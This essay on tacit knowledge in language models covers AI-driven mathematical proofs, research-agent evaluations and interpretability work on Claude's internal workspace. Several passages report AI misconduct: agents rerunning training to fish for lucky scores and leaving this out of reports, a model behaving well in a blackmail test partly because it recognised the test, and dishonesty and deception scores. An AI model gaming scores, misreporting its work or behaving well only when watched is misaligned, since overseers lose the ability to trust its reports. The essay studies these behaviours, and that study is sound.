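They expected models to solve the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two after it was published and discussed. Models have improved a great deal since April 2025, but a correct answer would now prove very little, because a newer model might have been trained on the published solution or might be better at detecting what has changed in a puzzle. A more informative test would be to write a batch of altered puzzles, keep them off the internet, and try them on each new generation of models. If newer models did better on those, published discussion of the puzzles couldn't explain the improvement.

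### A proof that went against the consensus

Unsolved mathematical problems provide a much harder test of this kind, since nobody has written down the answers. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points spaced one unit apart in a row give 99 such pairs, and a 10-by-10 grid with the same spacing gives 180.

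Erdős showed that a more cleverly scaled grid gives about n to the power 1 + C/(log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent falls slowly towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

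Most mathematicians had believed the unit distance conjecture, so a model that repeated the consensus would have been wrong. Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians checked the proof and published a simplified version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof, written in a computer proof-checking language, that assumes only two older theorems.

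The model used known tools from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers, but nobody had expected them to matter here. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". But human mathematicians also make many discoveries by using known tools in unexpected places, and we don't usually call this repeating what others have written.

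By July 2026, the AI model Fable had also helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which said, roughly, that if a set of polynomial formulas changes volumes by the same factor everywhere, another set of polynomial formulas can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is extremely quick to check, but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

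So Collins and Thorne are wrong that models fail as soon as they face new kinds of questions that people haven't written about. They could reply that mathematics is what they call a "hypernormal" science, in which everyone agrees on the procedures and researchers solve set puzzles. They expect machines to contribute to such sciences. But they also say that this work doesn't need creativity, whereas the number theorist Arul Shankar credits OpenAI's model with "original ingenious ideas".

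The proofs don't show that a model can judge what a community should take seriously, because a proof is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of its author. OpenAI gave its model a collection of Erdős's problems, including this one, which mathematicians had already come to see as important over decades. Thomas Bloom asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". OpenAI says that people still choose which problems matter. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, mathematicians are now examining what makes these problems unusual, to work out how AI might change the rest of their subject.

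### Knowing what is worth publishing

AI research is a better test of judgement, because no computer program can check whether a paper is worth publishing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two papers that were finished but not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

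The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. The first failing that Kirgis and colleagues list is poor judgement about the standard a paper has to meet.

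This looks like the sort of thing that researchers learn from each other, but the models could detect that the work wasn't good enough. The agents had asked AI reviewers for comments, and in dozens of rounds the reviewers never accepted a paper. They also raised many of the problems that the human authors later pointed out. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

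Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. A different company's model was also run on one of the questions and failed in nearly all the same ways.

The standard is also hard to define. Kirgis and colleagues mention that two NeurIPS conference committees reviewing the same papers disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. Clapham's paper was an easy case by comparison, so the agreement of ten physicists about it doesn't tell us how reliable their shared judgement is on a difficult one.

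*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test in which models had to invent a new way of training AI. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that the models hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs to try to get a lucky score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's report left out the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

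A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better, apparently because it recalled the human paper. This matches Collins and Thorne's description of a model that seems more inventive because of what people have written. But Astra still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1, which also seems to have recalled the paper, tried the human method and gave up after several failed experiments. The British laser builders had the same trouble working from published articles. It isn't clear whether the models were missing some unwritten trick or just lacked Chekhov's patience.

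Models are doing better at ordinary research work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested them on jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, including planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65 percent on average, whereas AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier attempt. But the average also covers jobs such as graphic design, so it doesn't show how well the models judge which projects are worth doing.

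Researchers could test Collins's claim by giving two copies of a model the same new physics papers, some sound, some fringe and some in between, before anyone had commented on them in public. One copy would have only the published literature, while the other would also have a research group's emails and recordings of its meetings. Each copy would pick the papers that deserved a closer look. The researchers would compare these picks with those of the group's members and, years later, with the papers that had held up. If the second copy did much better, Collins would be right that the group knew things it hadn't published, and a machine would have learned some of them.

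## What a language model does but cannot report

A model that picked up a physics research group's unwritten standards might be no better than the physicists at explaining them. Language models already wrongly describe how they do some things, such as adding two numbers.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

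But Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the network had worked differently. One part made a rough estimate of the total. Another found only the last digit, which is always 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. If the estimate puts the total from 88 to 97, only 95 is in that range and ends in 5, so the model doesn't need to carry anything.

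### Tracing a sum through the network

A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so looking at units one at a time reveals little. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues address this with a "replacement model". They train new, easier-to-interpret components to imitate parts of the original network. The pieces of these components, called features, each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then draw a graph of which features contributed to which others on the way to an answer.

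To find out what a feature does when the model adds, researchers could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that is active for 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and 76 + 9, but not for 36 + 58, responds to the last digits, 6 and 9. A feature that is active whenever the total is around 92 helps estimate the total.

The graph describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers also have to check it by changing activity in the original model. In *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model normally completes "The opposite of small is" with "large". When the researchers replaced the activity that represented "antonym" with activity that represented "synonym", it answered "little".

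The model's explanation of addition differs from its method because it learned the two in different ways. It could learn how people explain addition from their writing. But it also had to predict the answers to sums without any working, and training produced a method for this that nobody had described to it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

People give wrong accounts of themselves too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewers suggested it.

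Ben Newell and David Shanks have objected that position may not have been the reason for the shoppers' choices. Shoppers who compared the pairs from left to right, switching whenever a new pair seemed no worse than the previous one, would often choose the rightmost pair. They could then be telling the truth when they said they liked it. The Anthropic researchers had a stronger case because they could trace the steps behind a single answer rather than infer them from many people's choices.

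The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also compare the addition case with people's invented explanations, in a commentary written with colleagues (2026). It appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited to one of its papers. They say that people can introspect, but mostly on slow, step-by-step reasoning. An adult who adds 36 and 59 by carrying can report the carrying quite accurately, but when asked how they knew that 6 + 9 is 15, they can say only that they knew it.

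### One hundred sentences or twenty words

Claude's method of adding looks like tacit knowledge, since the model uses it though it can't describe it. But many different sets of rules would produce the same answers, so the answers alone don't show which rules the model uses. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem about grammar, asking how we could tell which rules guide a speaker who can't state any.

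The philosopher Gareth Evans answered with a toy language of ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences such as "Ann sings". Two speakers could understand all 100 sentences for different reasons. One might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, like phrases from a phrase book, while the other might know what the 20 words mean and have a rule for combining them.

But the two speakers would learn and forget differently. The speaker who knows the words can understand "Ann sings" the first time she hears it, even if she has only heard "Ann swims" and "Bob sings" before. If she forgets who Ann is, she loses all ten sentences about Ann, while the phrase-book speaker could forget just one of them.

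Martin Davies proposed that a speaker tacitly knows what "Ann" means if a single inner cause is at work whenever she understands a sentence about Ann. Claude's addition seems to meet this criterion. A model that had memorised every sum of two numbers below 100 separately would need 10,000 entries, but there are only 100 pairs of last digits. Claude's entry for 6 and 9 covers 200 of the sums, counting both orders. The researchers also found it at work outside arithmetic, when Claude had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

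Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he thought nothing constant could trigger the same inner cause each time. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that the representations don't have to be identical. Language models give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and similar lists can trigger the same process.

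Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, an early language model, by changing some of its weights. After one edit, the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edits mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts unchanged. If the model had stored each sentence separately, changing one would not have changed its paraphrases.

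The evidence has gaps. Some edits didn't carry over, and others changed unrelated facts. Another team found that edits worked about as well in parts of the network other than those where Meng's method had located a fact, so the method may not find where a fact is stored. In *What do language models know when they know language?*, a dissertation from later in 2025, Budding still calls the evidence preliminary.

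Davies also uses "tacit" differently from Polanyi. Davies's criterion tests whether one inner cause lies behind many answers, not whether anyone can put the knowledge into words, so it can count knowledge as tacit even when the model can state it, as the edited model can state that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Budding therefore separates knowledge that is hard to find inside a system from knowledge that nobody could describe even in principle. The barrier argument needs the second kind. Claude's way of adding is the first kind, because it took a lot of work to find but a child could follow a description of it.

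Polanyi would probably have rejected all these examples. For him, a person knows something by committing themselves to a claim and taking responsibility for its truth. Claude has made no such commitment to its answer of 95. Polanyi's use of the word "know" is reasonable, but it doesn't identify any sum that a machine will get wrong. If Denning relied on it, machines would lack human knowledge by definition, however much they could do.

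### Planting a thought and asking about it

Claude described its method of addition wrongly, but it may be right about itself in other cases. This is hard to test in conversation, because a model trained on people's descriptions of their minds can produce convincing descriptions of its own. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing the correct answer in advance.

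Lindsey first recorded the pattern of activations for a concept, such as bread. He then added that pattern to the model's activations while it processed something unrelated, told it that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. The emotion researchers steered Claude in the same way.

According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected thoughts in about 20 percent of trials without being trained to do so, and weaker models did much worse. Lindsey was most interested in how a model could tell that there was an injected thought. A model simply pushed towards the word "bread" could start writing about bread, but to report an injected thought before naming it, the model has to detect that something is unusual.

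When researchers repeated the test on large open models, the models could sometimes detect an injection without being able to identify it. They then guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple", much as the shoppers gave a plausible answer when they didn't have the right one.

### Reading the words a model hasn't written

Researchers can look for the parts of a model's processing that it would be able to report, without asking the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this with several Claude models. Its hypothesis comes from global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache helped to develop. According to the theory, the brain consists largely of specialised processes that work unconsciously and separately, and we become conscious of something when it enters a small shared "workspace" that many of these processes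 can use.

The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how strongly the current activations incline the model to use a given word, either now or later. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for a word w is:

score(w) = **u**_w · (J**h**)

Here **h** is the list of activations at one layer, a stage of the network's processing. J measures how a tiny change in **h** would change the last layer's activations, averaged over 1,000 texts. **u**_w is the list of numbers the model uses to turn those final activations into a score for w. Because J is an average, the lens picks out what the model is generally disposed to mention, whether or not it is about to do so.

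In one example, Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is not in the question or the answer, but it appears in the lens partway through. Swapping the "spider" pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

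The lens looks for words the model might use, so it will find things the model can report. The researchers therefore also checked whether the rest of the network could produce reports just as well. They recorded Claude's full representation of a concept, such as rugby, and split it into the part the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variance. They then asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, and replaced one part or the other with the matching part for a different sport. Replacing the readable part brought the new sport into Claude's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

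In 54 percent of trials in one test, Claude could also name concepts that the researchers had injected in this readable form. This was easier than Lindsey's task because the researchers had already supplied words in which the model claimed to notice something.

### Counting characters without a number

Some of Claude's processing doesn't go through this workspace. To continue text with fixed-width lines, a model needs to track how many characters it has used so that it breaks each line in the right place. Claude breaks lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did so. Changing every number in the forties to one in the sixties did not change where it broke the line.

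When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers appeared, and it answered 46. With the same change, it answered 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, its answer switched from F to S. Results were similar across 11 passages.

The model was therefore using a count that it put into reportable form only when someone asked. This differs from the addition case, where asking the model produced a false account. It also differs from most of Polanyi's examples, because asking cyclists how they balance doesn't usually make the answer available to them.

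Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar division in how Claude handled a Spanish passage. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", Claude called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the workspace's most active contents. Claude could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But the strongest suppression brought its accuracy close to zero on questions with an unstated step, like the one about the spider. Under suppression, it did much better on maths problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

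As Opus 4.5 mentally calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens also showed 21, then 42, then 49 in its workspace. Like a person, the model may have access to the results of its steps but not to how it carried them out.

### How clear the division is

The lens accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations, so more than nine-tenths lies outside the workspace. That proportion happens to match the iceberg, but it doesn't measure how much thinking is hidden, and neither did the volume of signals from the eye. Much of the variation outside the workspace appears to track grammar and layout.

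The iceberg model fits Claude better than it fits people in one respect, because Claude's known workspace consists almost entirely of words, while much of people's non-verbal thought is conscious. But the lens detects only words, so it would miss a wordless workspace if one existed. It also works poorly on concepts that take more than one token, the word or piece of a word that a model handles as a unit. The researchers cannot make sense of some of its readings and can read almost nothing in the first third of the network. Some of what looks unreportable may therefore just be something the lens cannot detect.

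Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, repeated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. In the invited commentaries, he says he is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but he is not convinced by all the finer details. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, accept that some representations are especially easy for the model to report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a single workspace, because separate mechanisms could make different ones available.

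There is good evidence that these models can report some of their processing but can't report the rest, or don't until asked. Researchers don't yet know what determines which processing gets reported. Anthropic adds that the experiments don't show whether Claude has experiences.

### Whether people and machines can read each other

Denning claims that humans and machines can never read each other's tacit knowledge, and infers that it may be impossible to align AI with human intentions. The addition case contradicts half of this claim, because people found and wrote down a method that Claude used but couldn't describe. Researchers have also found the emotion patterns that affect Claude's choices, and grandmasters seem to have learned some of AlphaZero's unnamed ideas.

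Language models have learned to work out which word "they" refers to without anyone writing down the common sense behind it, and GPT-4o found at least some habits in tutors' replies that the tutors' own method had left out. People and models each miss some of what the other does without stating it, but these few successes are enough to refute the claim that models can never learn tacit human knowledge.

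Denning could reply that these findings cover only a few of the millions of things such systems do. Finding one method of addition took specialised tools and a lot of interpretation. A more general approach is to translate activations directly into text. Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with a method it calls Natural Language Autoencoders. One network describes a set of activations in words, and another rebuilds the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that bring the rebuilt version closer to the original.

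Such descriptions can express relationships between ideas, whereas the Jacobian lens gives only a list of words. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods of this kind require much more computation and can invent details absent from the activations. A description may be accurate enough to rebuild the activations fairly well and still include something false. Researchers therefore have to check these descriptions just as they would check Claude's own account of its addition.

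Reading even part of a model's internal processing can help with alignment. In a blackmail test like the one in the emotion study, the finished version of Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the emails. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, which could not have been learned from the original 180 runs alone.

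Denning's worry applies more strongly to bad behaviour that has become routine. If a model can continue a Spanish passage without using its workspace, it might also carry out a well-practised deception without it. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and don't think monitoring the workspace is enough to make a model safe.

Alignment doesn't require people to understand everything a machine has learned. Employers can't read their accountants' tacit knowledge, so they rely on training, audits and records of past work. Audits are less reliable when a model can recognise them, so being able to look inside matters more with a machine than with an accountant. That doesn't mean anyone has to understand every habit the machine has learned, but Denning's inference depends on something close to that requirement.

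Training can also change a model's behavior without anyone specifying how its activations should change. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on tasks where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more common in the workspace, and removing a set of such words from it raised the score to 0.22.

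On a separate set of tasks with instructions to mislead users, training cut the model's deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the ethical words raised the score only to 0.23, so some of the improvement may have come from changes the lens could not detect.
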